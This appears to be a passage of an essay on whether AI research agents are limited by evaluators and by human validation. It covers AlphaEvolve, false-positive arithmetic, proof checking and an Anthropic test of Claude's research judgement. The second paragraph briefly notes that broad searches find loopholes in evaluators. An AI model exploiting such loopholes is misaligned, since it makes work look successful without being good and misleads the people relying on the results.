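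The opposing view is that designing an evaluator for an open question is the hard part of taste. If researchers had a program that could measure, with little compute, how well an SAE finds the true features of a real language model, they would already have solved much of the problem. Gideoni and colleagues note that people usually design both the evaluation and the search space by hand. Anthropic itself reports that large gaps remain between Claude and people in choosing goals, and says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

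Each view fits some kinds of problem, since experts took a few hours to set up some problems for AlphaEvolve and months to set up others. The first view also assumes that people design an evaluator only once, but in practice broad searches find loopholes in the evaluator that someone has to repair.

The rarer good ideas are, the more accurate the evaluator has to be. Suppose an evaluator wrongly passes one bad idea in 1,000. If one idea in 100 is good, a search of 100,000 ideas finds 1,000 good ones and about 99 false ones, so most of the ideas that pass are good. If only one in 10,000 is good, it finds ten good ones and about 100 false ones, so a person has to examine about 11 candidates for each good idea. Broad search is most useful when good ideas are rare, but that is also when a slightly flawed evaluator leaves people with the most checking per good idea.

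AI could do more of that checking itself. DeBardeleben raises this as a serious objection to his own argument that validation will become the bottleneck, since selecting and validating results both involve reasoning. He answers that reasoning can't replace a measurement that nobody has made, or an institution that has to take responsibility for a decision. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on Aletheia, expects mathematicians to suffer "proof indigestion" unless automatic checking becomes standard. He thinks this checking will have to combine formal proof with checking in ordinary language.

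To test whether Claude's judgement is improving, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. But on 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. In both sets, a person had already chosen the problem to work on.
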